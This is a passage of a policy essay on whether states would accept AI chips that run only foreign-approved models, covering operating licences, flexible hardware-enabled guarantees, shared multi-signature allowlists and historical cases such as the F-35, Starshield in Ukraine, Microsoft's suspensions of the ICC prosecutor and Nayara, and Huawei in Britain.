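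This example describes an operating licence. With an allowlist, one approval would cover a model on every chip. When that approval expired, the ministry's model would stop everywhere on the same day, but the chips could still run other approved models. To idle all 100,000 chips, the controlling party would have to withdraw approval for every model the state could use. That would be easy if each country had its own list, but on a shared list it would also hurt other countries.

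A ban also loses sales for the controlling party's companies, as Nvidia found with the H20. Refusing to renew a permission loses no sale, because the buyer has already paid for the chips, though it might put off future customers. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules "can also very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the chips.

### Weaponized interdependence

Political scientists have studied similar positions of power in finance and communications. Farrell and Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where others already are. Businesses usually build these hubs to save money, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against other countries in two ways.

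The "panopticon effect" comes from watching what passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else. The "chokepoint effect" comes from limiting or punishing others' use of the hub. Both depend on the hub being so useful that others can't easily avoid using it.

A body that approved models for many countries could both monitor their AI work and block it. Applications would show which governments were developing which models. Operating licences could reveal more. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that each unlock a fixed amount of computing, so how often an owner requested a new one would show how heavily the chips were being used. The body could then block use by withholding a signature. A chip that only reports its location would allow some monitoring but no blocking, unless it stops working when a report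 is missed.

Farrell and Newman distinguish control of a hub from ordinary dependence on one supplier because a hub also gives its controller leverage over third parties. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some that might have had no presence in the United States. If chips in forty countries ran only models approved by the same body, that body could likewise refuse models from any developer that worked with a sanctioned country, and the forty governments would then be enforcing a foreign policy they had not chosen.

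A government with authority over a hub also needs domestic laws and institutions that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both watch and exclude others through the network that banks use for payment messages. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' help but lacked the institutions to demand that other states be cut off. A buyer state should therefore examine the law of the country where the approving body is based, as well as the body's promises. If that country's government can order the body to reject a model or hand over the applications it receives, the body's good intentions offer little protection.

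Some buyers could retaliate. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the same two scholars, argues that other powers now have chokepoints of their own. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, so a country that blocked Chinese AI models might lose materials its own factories need. Few buyers of AI chips have anything comparable. The threat of retaliation may discourage the foreign party from refusing to approve a model, but it does not enable a buyer to run an unapproved one.

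### What researchers on hardware governance concede

Some of the clearest statements of the sovereignty problem come from people who study or promote these controls. In a taxonomy of hardware mechanisms, Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement "political, not technical", because disablement would create a single point of leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Ansari rates the technology as needing research and development, but its political feasibility one level lower, as speculative, and adds that better engineering alone cannot settle the conflict. This is a judgement from the research literature, not a survey of governments, so it is better evidence that the problem is real than of how many states would refuse.

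Ansari also cites an earlier admission by Petrie and colleagues, in slightly stronger words than they used. In the taxonomy, fully automatic compliance checks on the chip are unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as a violation of sovereignty. Petrie and colleagues wrote only that a binding international ruleset "could be perceived as violating states' sovereignty", but they also made clear that this problem would remain even if engineers solved all the technical ones.

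The original admission is also about rules that states had agreed on. If even those could look like a violation, rules set by one foreign party would be much harder to defend.

Petrie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their chips could preserve sovereignty. The same hardware could either enforce rules or only verify claims about its use, and they argue that chips set up only for verification would give states no new coercive power. Aarne and Petrie add that users would know what they were reporting and could refuse an illegal demand. The buyer would therefore make the final decision, but a government willing to face the consequences could run any model it liked.

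Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that if chips locked whenever states failed to agree on the next update, one approver could "extract excessive concessions from others" by withholding its signature. The danger would be greater if that state had secretly found a way to free its own chips from the lock, since it could then disable everyone else's while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie suggest ways to share the power to approve updates, but these also have weaknesses.

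O'Gara and colleagues leave open who should issue licences, which they regard as mainly a policy question. But they assume that access to large-scale computing should follow "commonsense rules, agreed by democratic nations". A buyer state outside that group would have to obey rules it had no part in making, and even a member with a say in the rules could be outvoted.

### Buyers already depend on foreign suppliers

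Supporters can point out that most countries already rely on foreign companies for chips, software updates and repairs. This argument is most persuasive for a government that rents its computing, because cloud providers can already suspend a customer's account or refuse to run a particular model. Ansari counts this among the controls available today. A ministry that uses a foreign provider's data centre would give up little by also accepting an operating licence.

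A ministry with chips in its own building would give up much more. The reply works there only if the new power would be no greater than the supplier's existing power, and the example of the 100,000 chips shows that it would be far greater. The supplier's role would also change, because a company that sells a government its servers can be slow with repairs but doesn't normally decide whether the government's own software is acceptable.

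Supporters have a better case when the alternative is no chips at all. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable monitoring and control could reduce the need for wider export bans, especially for countries that are neither adversaries nor close allies of the United States. A state that would otherwise be cut off may be better off with restricted chips, despite the power it gives up. However, it would need a firm commitment from the exporting government, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that officials might want extremely high confidence in the controls before relaxing any ban. The state's choice is also less free if the government offering restricted chips is the one blocking unrestricted chips.

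### States limit their own freedom by treaty

Governments routinely agree to limits on what they may do. In the 1923 Wimbledon case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the right to enter into international engagements is an attribute of state sovereignty. A government that joined an agreement on approved models would be using its sovereignty in the same way as one that accepts limits on chemical weapons.

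That comparison holds only if the state itself has consented. A neocloud that buys restricted chips can accept the terms for its own business, but not for its government or for the hospitals that rent from it. The state's consent also has to cover later changes to the list. If a parliament approved a ban on models that help people make biological weapons, the body that controls the list would need to ask again to add political content to its criteria.

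The strongest agreement would also be reciprocal, applying the same list and waiting times to chips in the controlling party's own country. The location checks in the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would not meet this standard, because they exempt chips inside the United States. States sometimes accept unequal terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and nearly every other state has joined it. But those states were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology and progress towards disarmament, so an unequal chip agreement would presumably have to offer something of similar value.

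The comparison with existing treaties is weakest on the right to leave. A state can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, works with the consent of member states and, as Ansari points out, cannot switch off their power stations remotely. A state that left an agreement based on 90-day permissions could lose the use of all its restricted chips in about three months, the same length as the nuclear treaty's notice period.

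In practice, only a country that could make its own chips would be free to withdraw. Aarne and Petrie expect such a country to withdraw gradually, by producing unrestricted chips again, but note that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. For other countries, a right to withdraw would mean little unless their chips kept working afterwards.

Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which a chip's owner accepts a rule for a fixed time, cannot cancel it early and can prove to others that it is in force. When the commitment expires, the rule stops applying and the chip keeps running. The buyer would then have the right to leave, but other states would have to accept that a government planning to break the agreement could wait for its commitment to expire. If everyone promised to renew well before the deadline, a failure to renew would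 give the other states some warning.

### Some harm crosses borders

The most serious reply is that a state's freedom to run any model it likes can endanger people elsewhere. If a model could help someone design a dangerous virus, the neighbours of the country running it would have a strong claim to a say in whether it runs. Barnett discusses chips that run only approved models with this situation in mind.

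Barnett's argument supports a narrower restriction than a general allowlist. Under the agreement Barnett describes, countries could keep running existing models freely as long as none was catastrophically dangerous. An allowlist introduced before any such model existed would block the education ministry's language model by default, along with thousands of other harmless models that nobody had examined. Supporters would have to show that the danger was great enough to justify blocking them, or that a narrower rule, such as one limited to the most capable models, would not work.

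The reply also applies only where the model itself is the danger. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip used to search for weaknesses in a computer system cannot detect whether its user means to repair or exploit them. A body that approves models would have the same difficulty. If it approved a model good at finding such weaknesses, criminals could use it, but refusing would prevent banks from using it to defend themselves. Either decision would trade one country's risks against another's, and a foreign body would be accountable to only some of the people affected.

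Even if some models were proven dangerous, that would not settle who should decide which models run. A harmful model can come from the controlling party's laboratories as easily as from the buyer's, so the buyer has just as much reason to want a check on what runs abroad. Barnett expects lasting restraint to depend on states being able to verify one another's compliance. A controlling party that exempted its own chips would be asking other states to accept a risk that it would not accept from them.

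## How have states treated other technology that a foreign party could switch off?

When the supplier's government was an ally or they had no good substitute, states have mostly kept technology that a foreign party could disable. They have replaced it when they distrusted that government and could buy or build something else. Actual cut-offs have affected these decisions less than one might expect. Ukraine kept using a US satellite service after reporting restrictions on it, while Britain ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks without public evidence that Huawei had ever disabled a network.

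Most of these cases concern the power to stop or weaken a product. A few also involve limits on how the buyer can use it, which are closer to a model allowlist.

### The F-35 and US support

In March 2025, after Washington cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, European media revived a claim that the United States could remotely disable the F-35, a US stealth fighter that many allies fly. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that "there is no kill switch," according to Breaking Defense (2025). Belgian and Swiss authorities had already rejected the claim. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* also finds no evidence of a switch, but argues that Washington could get the same result more slowly by withdrawing support.

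The jets need parts and repairs that the US government and its contractors largely control. Many of the electronics boxes are sealed, and operators have to send them to designated facilities for maintenance. Before a mission, crews also load data files that describe enemy air defences and help the pilot choose the route where radar is least likely to detect the jet. A unit in the United States provides the facilities to program and test these files for partner countries, and US policy bars those countries from running independent tests elsewhere. Without this support, a fleet could fly for a while on stored parts, but its jets would be easier to shoot down.

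The United States has expelled one buyer, Turkey, from the F-35 programme. It did so in 2019, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles, and withheld jets that Turkey had already paid for. Turkey has since flown its own stealth fighter while negotiating to rejoin the programme. The expulsion shows that the United States will stop deliveries to an ally, but not that it can disable a jet in service.

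Most F-35 buyers have stayed in the programme. Israel is the only operator to have negotiated the right to fly the jet outside the US-run logistics network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, and it still needs parts from abroad. Britain asked for its own laboratory to program the jet's data files, but the United States refused in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

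Canada has hesitated most visibly over the F-35. It agreed in 2023 to buy 88 of the jets, but Prime Minister Mark Carney later ordered a review, and by October 2026 the country had committed to only 16, according to Buckby's *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (2026). The Swedish company Saab is offering its Gripen fighter instead. Canada accepted its first two F-35s that month, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026). In November the Pentagon accused Canada of failing as a credible defence partner, partly because of the review, according to Euronews' *Pentagon accuses Canada of failing as a credible defence partner* (2026). A buyer that looks for an alternative may therefore strain relations with the seller's government before it has replaced anything.

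Some F-35 orders have shrunk for reasons other than the kill-switch fears. Switzerland now expects about 30 jets instead of 36, which Larson (2026), in *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter*, attributes to rising costs. Cost also matters in Canada, where the head of procurement has called the F-35 unaffordable.

### Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine

SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet service, and Starshield, a more secure version for governments and armed forces. Ukrainian forces use Starlink mostly for communications. They use Starshield to steer interceptor drones into Russian attack drones and to strike targets far behind the front line.

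In mid-October 2026, two well-known Ukrainian drone specialists reported that SpaceX had restricted terminals at the front, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). Service recovered, but in November President Volodymyr Zelensky said Starshield had been limited again, this time to 161 km/h (100 mph). A terminal that exceeds such a limit loses its connection, and the pilot loses the video feed. Cook reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026) that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly only half as fast as before. Zelensky said Russian strikes had got through because interceptors could not reach jet-powered drones in time.

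It is still unclear who was responsible for the Starshield speed limits in Ukraine. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, acknowledged closing a "loophole" in Starlink after accusing Ukraine of breaking its terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks. He said limits on Starshield were up to the US government. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the October slowdown himself, though its sources disagreed about the circumstances (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). SpaceX denied making any change in November, and Zelensky said the company had blamed a technical issue. US senators demanded to know who had given the order (Bellini, 2026, *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*). In early December, NATO still could not tell who was responsible (Vivdych, 2026, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*).

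Musk admitted restricting Starlink, so SpaceX's ability to do so is well established. The evidence for a deliberate Starshield cap comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and soldiers. Their accounts agree, but SpaceX contradicts them. Either way, Ukraine had a serious problem and nobody to appeal to, because the company and the government each had a reason to blame the other.

Ukraine has kept using both services. It has no real alternative, as Cook notes in *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (2026). Ukraine is developing its own satellite communications system, but its officials admit that it won't come close to replacing SpaceX's.

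The speed limit is closer to a restriction on workloads than a kill switch is, because users could no longer do certain things with the terminals, although the terminals still worked. But the limit was one general rule, so whoever set it did not have to approve each flight.

### Microsoft, the International Criminal Court and Nayara

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people accused of war crimes and genocide, relied on Microsoft for much of its work. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. US companies that serve a sanctioned person risk fines of $1 million, and individuals who do so risk up to twenty years in prison. Khan then lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, according to Associated Press reporting described in *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

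Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court. His denial left open whether it had cut off one person, and Microsoft itself referred to the "disconnection" of a sanctioned official. In February 2026, a Microsoft executive told British MPs that the court had decided to cut Khan off, according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later apologised for an inaccuracy in that evidence and asked Parliament to correct the record. Khan's loss of access is well documented, but it is not clear who disconnected him.

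The court first backed up its evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with it. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, open-source software from a company owned by the German government. The change covers about 1,800 workstations, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the court had decided to give up every IT system owned by companies under US jurisdiction. This is a large task because the prosecutor's office also stores and analyses its evidence with software from several US companies.

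Using European suppliers did not fully protect the court either. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the ICC for fear of US sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). A fallback supplier is much less useful if it might also withdraw for fear of the same foreign government.

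In October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. Sputnik's *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026), relaying a Dutch newspaper, reported that the US Treasury had issued a licence the same day allowing US technology companies to keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software. A month later Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) reported that the sanctions were blocking Microsoft services. The accounts conflict, and Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, is a weak source. If the licence exists as described, the court's remaining US software depends on a permission that Washington can withdraw, much as a restricted chip would depend on its operating licence.

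Microsoft also cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%, in effect applying European sanctions inside India. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then suspended the refiner's email, messaging and access to company data. Nayara complained that it had paid for its licences in full and that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension.

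After Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, the company sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored them on 30 July, just before the hearing, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). That article dates the suspension to 28 July, while Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* puts it about a week earlier. During the suspension, staff used email from the Indian company Rediff, which could not recover their old messages. The replacement would have been adequate with months of preparation, but it was of limited use at such short notice.

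Nayara returned to Microsoft, which tried to reassure other customers. Microsoft offered European governments a contract clause that keeps open the option of going to court if a foreign government orders it to suspend cloud services, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Three months after the Nayara dispute, it promised Indian customers notice and legal action, according to PTI's *Microsoft Updates Compliance After Nayara Fiasco*. These promises help only if a court acts before the customer runs out of time.

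The German software company SAP provided a more practical fallback when it agreed to keep Microsoft's cloud running for its government clients if a foreign government tried to cut it off (Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025)). Those clients would keep the US product with a European company operating it, but they would presumably still depend on Microsoft for later updates.

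### China's own trusted computing standard

Many computers contain a small security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It stores secret keys and records which software the computer loaded at startup, making remote attestation possible. An industry group founded mostly by US companies wrote the TPM standard.

China restricted foreign encryption products, and for years PC makers often sold computers there without a working Trusted Platform Module (TPM). In 2007 China's cryptography regulator published a specification for a Chinese equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which used Chinese encryption methods. Chinese companies then built chips to that specification. A later version of the international TPM standard also supports Chinese encryption methods, which reduced the differences between the Chinese and international designs.

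There is no public evidence that anyone used a TPM to disable a Chinese computer. The chip normally has no such function, although software makers can design a program to run only if the TPM's records match what they expect. China was responding to the possibility that foreigners would decide which software its computers treated as trustworthy. It rejected foreign control over the standard and the cryptography, but not attestation itself.

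The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is technically the closest case to a model allowlist, because both rely on a chip that identifies software. Foreign control of TPMs was also a much easier problem to solve, since a TPM is a small, cheap part that many companies can make. Building a competitive AI accelerator is far harder, even for China.

### How the United States and its allies treat Chinese equipment

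Western governments have been in the buyer's position too. Mobile networks that use Huawei equipment depend on the company for updates and support, so a government that controlled Huawei could in principle use that access to spy on or disrupt them. Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, and the United States has spent billions of dollars helping small carriers remove Chinese equipment.

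Britain first tried inspecting Huawei's products. From 2010 a centre that Huawei paid for and British intelligence oversaw examined them, including their source code. It found serious flaws in the software, which British officials did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. In January 2020 the government allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G, but six months later it told operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that new US export rules had cut Huawei off from chips it relied on, so officials could no longer vouch for its future products. The government expected the decision to cost up to £2 billion and, with earlier limits, to delay 5G by two to three years.

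Britain's main worry about Huawei, like China's about the H20, was what a foreign state could order a company to do later. No British official publicly showed that Huawei had built in a way to shut down a network.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department banned the sale of internet-connected cars containing certain Chinese or Russian technology, starting with software in 2027 models. It argued that foreign adversaries could collect data from such cars or manipulate them remotely, but it did not have to show that anyone had done so. The ban caused little disruption because few Chinese cars were on US roads.

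Some of the suspected powers are real. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested a Chinese electric bus and found that its maker, Yutong, could reach the battery and power controls through a mobile connection and, in theory, stop the bus. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused this access. It kept its Yutong buses and announced stricter security requirements for future purchases.

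Solar inverters in American homes have been switched off remotely. These devices convert the current from solar panels into the kind the grid carries, and most connect to the internet for updates. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message that they were not allowed there. The cause was apparently a commercial dispute over who could sell them, not an order from Beijing.

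Chinese companies make most of the world's solar inverters, so replacing them all would be slow and expensive. Lithuania passed a law that barred Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations but let owners keep the equipment. This approach works because an inverter can convert current without its maker's help, so it would not work for a chip that needs a foreign signature before it will run a model.

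The United States and its allies apply to China much the same reasoning that critics apply to foreign-controlled AI chips. They restricted Chinese equipment without waiting for proof of a backdoor, and Britain decided to remove Huawei from its networks even though a centre there inspected the company's equipment. Supporters of US-controlled chips could reply that independent courts and a free press make Washington safer to depend on than Beijing. That argument is reasonable for a close ally but less persuasive to a country that has seen US sanctions affect an international court, and either buyer would still have to trust a foreign government.

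### Which explanation fits best?

| Product and buyer | Power of the foreign party | Was it used? | Buyer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35, US allies | Withhold parts, repairs and mission data | Not against jets in service; the US expelled Turkey in 2019 | Most kept buying; Israel gained some independence; Canada is reviewing its order |
| Starlink and Starshield, Ukraine | Limit or cut connections | Yes for Starlink; disputed for Starshield | Kept both; is building a partial fallback |
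| Microsoft services, ICC | Disconnect one user or the whole court | One official lost access; who disconnected him is unclear | Is replacing US software |
| Microsoft services, Nayara | Suspend accounts and access to data | Yes, for between two days and about a week | Used a stopgap, sued and returned to Microsoft |
| TPM security chips, China | Set the standard for trusted software | No public evidence | Created its own standard |
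| Huawei 5G equipment, Britain | Disrupt networks or withhold support | No public evidence | Ordered removal by the end of 2027 |
| Chinese car technology, United States | Collect data or manipulate cars remotely | No public evidence | Banned it in advance |
| Chinese solar inverters, Lithuania | Switch off or change settings remotely | Not in Lithuania; someone disabled Deye inverters in the US | Kept the equipment but barred remote control |

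A past cut-off does not reliably predict whether buyers will replace a product. Britain and China replaced foreign products that had no known cut-offs, while Nayara and Ukraine kept products after losing some or all of the service. Cut-offs do seem to make buyers look for fallbacks. The ICC began its move only after Khan lost his email, and Microsoft changed its contracts because customers elsewhere had noticed.

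Military use doesn't explain much either. Israel's armed forces insisted strongly on independence, but most users of the F-35 and Starshield, the most military products in the table, have stayed. This is probably because advanced weapons have few substitutes, so the buyers with the most to lose from a shutdown are often the least able to leave.

Together, alliance ties and the quality of alternatives best explain how states have responded. Ties mostly determine how much evidence a government demands before it acts. US allies have tolerated known dependence on American parts and software, but they restricted Huawei over the mere possibility of Chinese interference. Alternatives determine what a worried government can do. Britain could turn to Ericsson and Nokia, but Lithuania kept its Chinese inverters and Ukraine kept SpaceX.

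Neither an available substitute nor distrust of the supplier is enough alone to make a buyer switch. Many African and Asian countries kept buying from Huawei even though Ericsson and Nokia also sell there. Lithuania distrusted its Chinese inverters but didn't remove them.

IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that in 2025 India's space regulator decided to end authorisation for two satellites of AsiaSat, whose biggest shareholder is a company owned by the Chinese government. Broadcasters would have to find other satellites, although no cut-off had been reported. That same summer Microsoft did cut off an Indian refiner, but the refiner stayed with Microsoft. India's rivalry with China and the greater difficulty of replacing a company's entire office system probably each explain part of the difference. The comparison is rough because a regulator made one decision and a private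 company made the other.

Ties between governments can also weaken faster than buyers can change suppliers. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said in November 2026 that Washington knew European countries could not protect their citizens without US satellites. Canada is now reconsidering a purchase of aircraft that it agreed to only in 2023. An ally's past purchases are therefore better evidence that it had few choices than that it will trust the supplier in the future.

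These cases cannot show how often buyers object. Journalists cover disputes more than quiet purchases, so well-documented cases probably overstate how often governments resist. The ICC and Nayara are also not states, and there are too few cases to separate the causes reliably, especially for the F-35, whose buyers are nearly all US allies with few other options.

None of these cases required a foreign party to approve each program the buyer ran, and this is the most important difference from a model allowlist. The F-35 comes closest, because partners rely on a US unit to program and test mission data files that their jets need to fight well. But the Swiss defence ministry says Switzerland needs no consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Microsoft could suspend Nayara's accounts, but the refiner's staff could open spreadsheets without Microsoft reviewing them first.

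## Could the controls be designed so that no single state holds them?

Engineers could make chips that accept a change to an allowlist only after several governments have signed it, so that no state could change the list alone. Nobody has built such a system. The closest proposal would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically, and Ansari rates it as speculative. Even if states shared the keys, the others could outvote a buyer on what its own chips run, and every state would have to trust the companies that made the chips.

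### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025. Rival governments might accept limits on AI if a neutral inspector could check that everyone obeyed, but they would struggle to find one they all trusted. A flexHEG would instead check compliance from a device next to each chip.

The design starts with a sealed, tamper-resistant enclosure around the chip and its memory. Sensors detect intrusion, for example by measuring a fine conductive mesh in the walls, whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign a believable report. A stricter version also blows microscopic fuses to ruin the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the rest of the electronics so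 that nobody can trigger it remotely and use it as a kill switch. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, admit that a government could probably defeat today's best enclosures, at a cost per chip that is hard to estimate.

A small second processor inside the enclosure, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It reads the data going in and out, and encrypts and signs what leaves. When many chips train a model together, each guarantee processor records how much arithmetic its chip has done and sends the record along with the results. The processors can add up these records and certify that training used less computing than an agreed limit, without revealing the exact amount or the model's design.

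The ruleset specifies what the guarantee processor checks and whether it blocks forbidden work or only certifies facts. A model allowlist would need a blocking ruleset, under which the processor would let weights reach the chip only if they matched an approved entry.

New rules would arrive as firmware updates, which the guarantee processor would install only if enough different authorised parties had provided valid signatures. A full rewrite could require more signatures than a small adjustment, and an update could change who may sign the next one. To prevent owners from ignoring stricter rules, each version would expire after a set period, and the processor would block a return to older versions. Isolated data centres could take part because staff could carry updates in by hand.

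Petrie and colleagues require the device to be open source and auditable because it would see everything its owner's chip did, and no government would trust a rival's word about such a device. Aarne and Petrie warn that publishing the design may not be enough. They cite suspicions that the NSA planted subtle weaknesses in two public encryption standards, one of them the Dual EC algorithm that Juniper used. They want designers from rival states to justify each design choice to one another, so that any unexplained choice stands out. The accelerator's own design could stay secret, because the guarantee processor would treat it as a black box.

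An open design would therefore help with the backdoor objection but not with the sovereignty objection. David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEGs, originally wanted to prevent abuse of the rules as well. The device would have checked everything itself, reported to nobody and rejected any later update that made it report. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, concluded that early versions probably could not do this. To reject an update that added a kill switch, the firmware would need a precise definition of a kill switch, which would be very hard to write. So a buyer could not rely on the hardware to limit future rules.

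A baseline ruleset would offer the buyer more limited protection. If the current rules expired, the chip would fall back on permissions that nobody could revoke, such as running small clusters freely or running particular models already judged safe. An education ministry could then keep using its language model whatever the other states decided. But nobody could recall that model if it later proved dangerous, or reliably correct a mistake in the baseline. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult to implement in the earliest devices.

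### Reporting without the power to disable

A flexHEG that only reported would be simpler to build. According to Petrie and Aarne, its enclosure would only have to show that someone had opened it, so it would need no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery. Updates could be voluntary, because each certificate would include the version of the rules it covered. Without fuses, licences or forced updates, the system would give foreign governments no way to stop the chip, and the owner could refuse any update that added such a control.

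Location checks could work in a similar way. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could measure its distance from known servers and report only that it was inside an allowed area. If the chip accepted servers run by several states, no single state could stop the check by switching off its own servers.

Reporting therefore answers most of the sovereignty objection but only part of the backdoor objection. Other governments could still punish a refusal to report by withholding new chips.

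The main drawback is that a report cannot stop a dangerous model, so states that want protection from such models would have to rely on threats of retaliation. Retaliation would come too late if a forbidden model could do catastrophic damage within hours. Aarne and Petrie thought such rapid damage implausible, but they were writing in April 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since.

### Re-running samples of work elsewhere

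Other checks would take place outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers separate hardware for checking. It describes security as especially difficult when the same chip both does the work and checks it, and gives the example of a certified Intel security module that a graduate student broke with a laptop in 2020.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called partial re-running. The owner keeps a private record of a training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at intervals. A verifier picks short stretches of the run at random and repeats them in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. If the results match, the record is probably genuine. To stop an owner from inventing the record afterwards, the chip could save hashes of its memory at random moments, and the owner would later have to produce memory contents that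 match those hashes.

A small sample can expose a fairly small lie. If a share f of the stretches is false and the verifier repeats s of them:

chance of finding at least one false stretch = 1 − (1 − f)ˢ

If 1% of the stretches in a record are false, a verifier who repeats 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding a false one. In a record of 100,000 stretches, the verifier would repeat only 0.3% of the work.

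The method could also test whether an owner had kept to an allowlist. The owner would declare which approved model had handled each batch of requests, and the verifier would rerun a sample. A hospital would then have to either let patients' data into the trusted facility or exclude it and leave those requests unchecked.

Re-running gives nobody the power to stop a chip, so it avoids the worst of the sovereignty objection. In its simplest form, it also needs no new parts in the buyer's chips. But it tests only the work the owner has declared. To show that nothing else ran, the owner would have to account for all its chips' time, and ordinary inefficiency makes that difficult. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations that actually took 1.5 × 10²⁵, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A dishonest owner could pass off forbidden work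 as such repetition.

### Five states sharing one allowlist

Five states could share a model allowlist, each holding its own signing key. Chips would accept a change once any three states had signed it. A thief would then need three keys instead of one, which makes the backdoor objection less serious.

If a change needs k signatures out of n, a group can block it by refusing to sign, provided that too few signers are left:

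states needed to block a change = n − k + 1

Suppose three of five states must sign to approve or revoke a model. Two states then cannot revoke a model on their own or keep out one that the other three want, but any three can revoke or block a model.

| Signatures needed | States needed to block | Who can outvote one state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Any three of the other four |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | The other four together |
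| 5 of 5 | 1 | Nobody |

If every change needs three signatures, the state whose education ministry has a new language model can get it approved fairly easily, because it needs only two partners. But any three of the other states can later revoke the model. If every change needs four signatures, all four other states must act together to revoke it, though the ministry's state needs three partners to get the model approved, and any two states can block it.

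Separate thresholds would remove this conflict. With three signatures to add a model and four to remove one, the ministry could get its model approved with two partners and keep it unless all the other states signed to remove it. But any two states could also keep a harmful model on the list. A treaty meant mainly to keep out dangerous models might instead require four signatures to add a model and two to remove one. Doubtful models would then rarely be approved, but two hostile states could remove a model that a country's schools depended on.

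The thresholds therefore depend on which mistake the states fear more. They might compromise by letting any two states suspend a model for 30 days while requiring four to remove it permanently. They would also have to limit repeated suspensions, or two states could keep a model suspended indefinitely.

Expiring approvals could undermine all of this. Suppose approvals last 90 days, and adding or renewing a model takes four signatures. Any two states could then end an approval by declining to renew it, even if formal removal also takes four. Renewal would need a lower threshold than adding a model.

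Aarne and Petrie propose something similar for rulesets. If the states could not agree on the next version, a smaller group, perhaps even a single state, could extend the current one. If there were five states and any one of them could sign the extension, chips would stop only if all five refused.

Easy renewal also makes cheating easier. A state could publicly sign a stricter list, then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that a newer list existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips prove which version they run, though a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Another remedy would be to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers every signature and will not sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. Ansari also finds no settled answer to how states should manage the keys or what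 should happen when a state does not respond.

Five signatures protect against a single controlling party only if the signers are independent. If three signatures are enough and three of the five signers are close allies, those allies can act as a single party. Countries outside the five would still have no say. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states one collective vote, but a bloc could outvote one of its members and then use the bloc's signature to block that country's model. Aarne and Petrie also expect powerful states to demand a veto, which would make all changes harder, including the removal of a dangerous model.

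### Trust in the companies that make the chips

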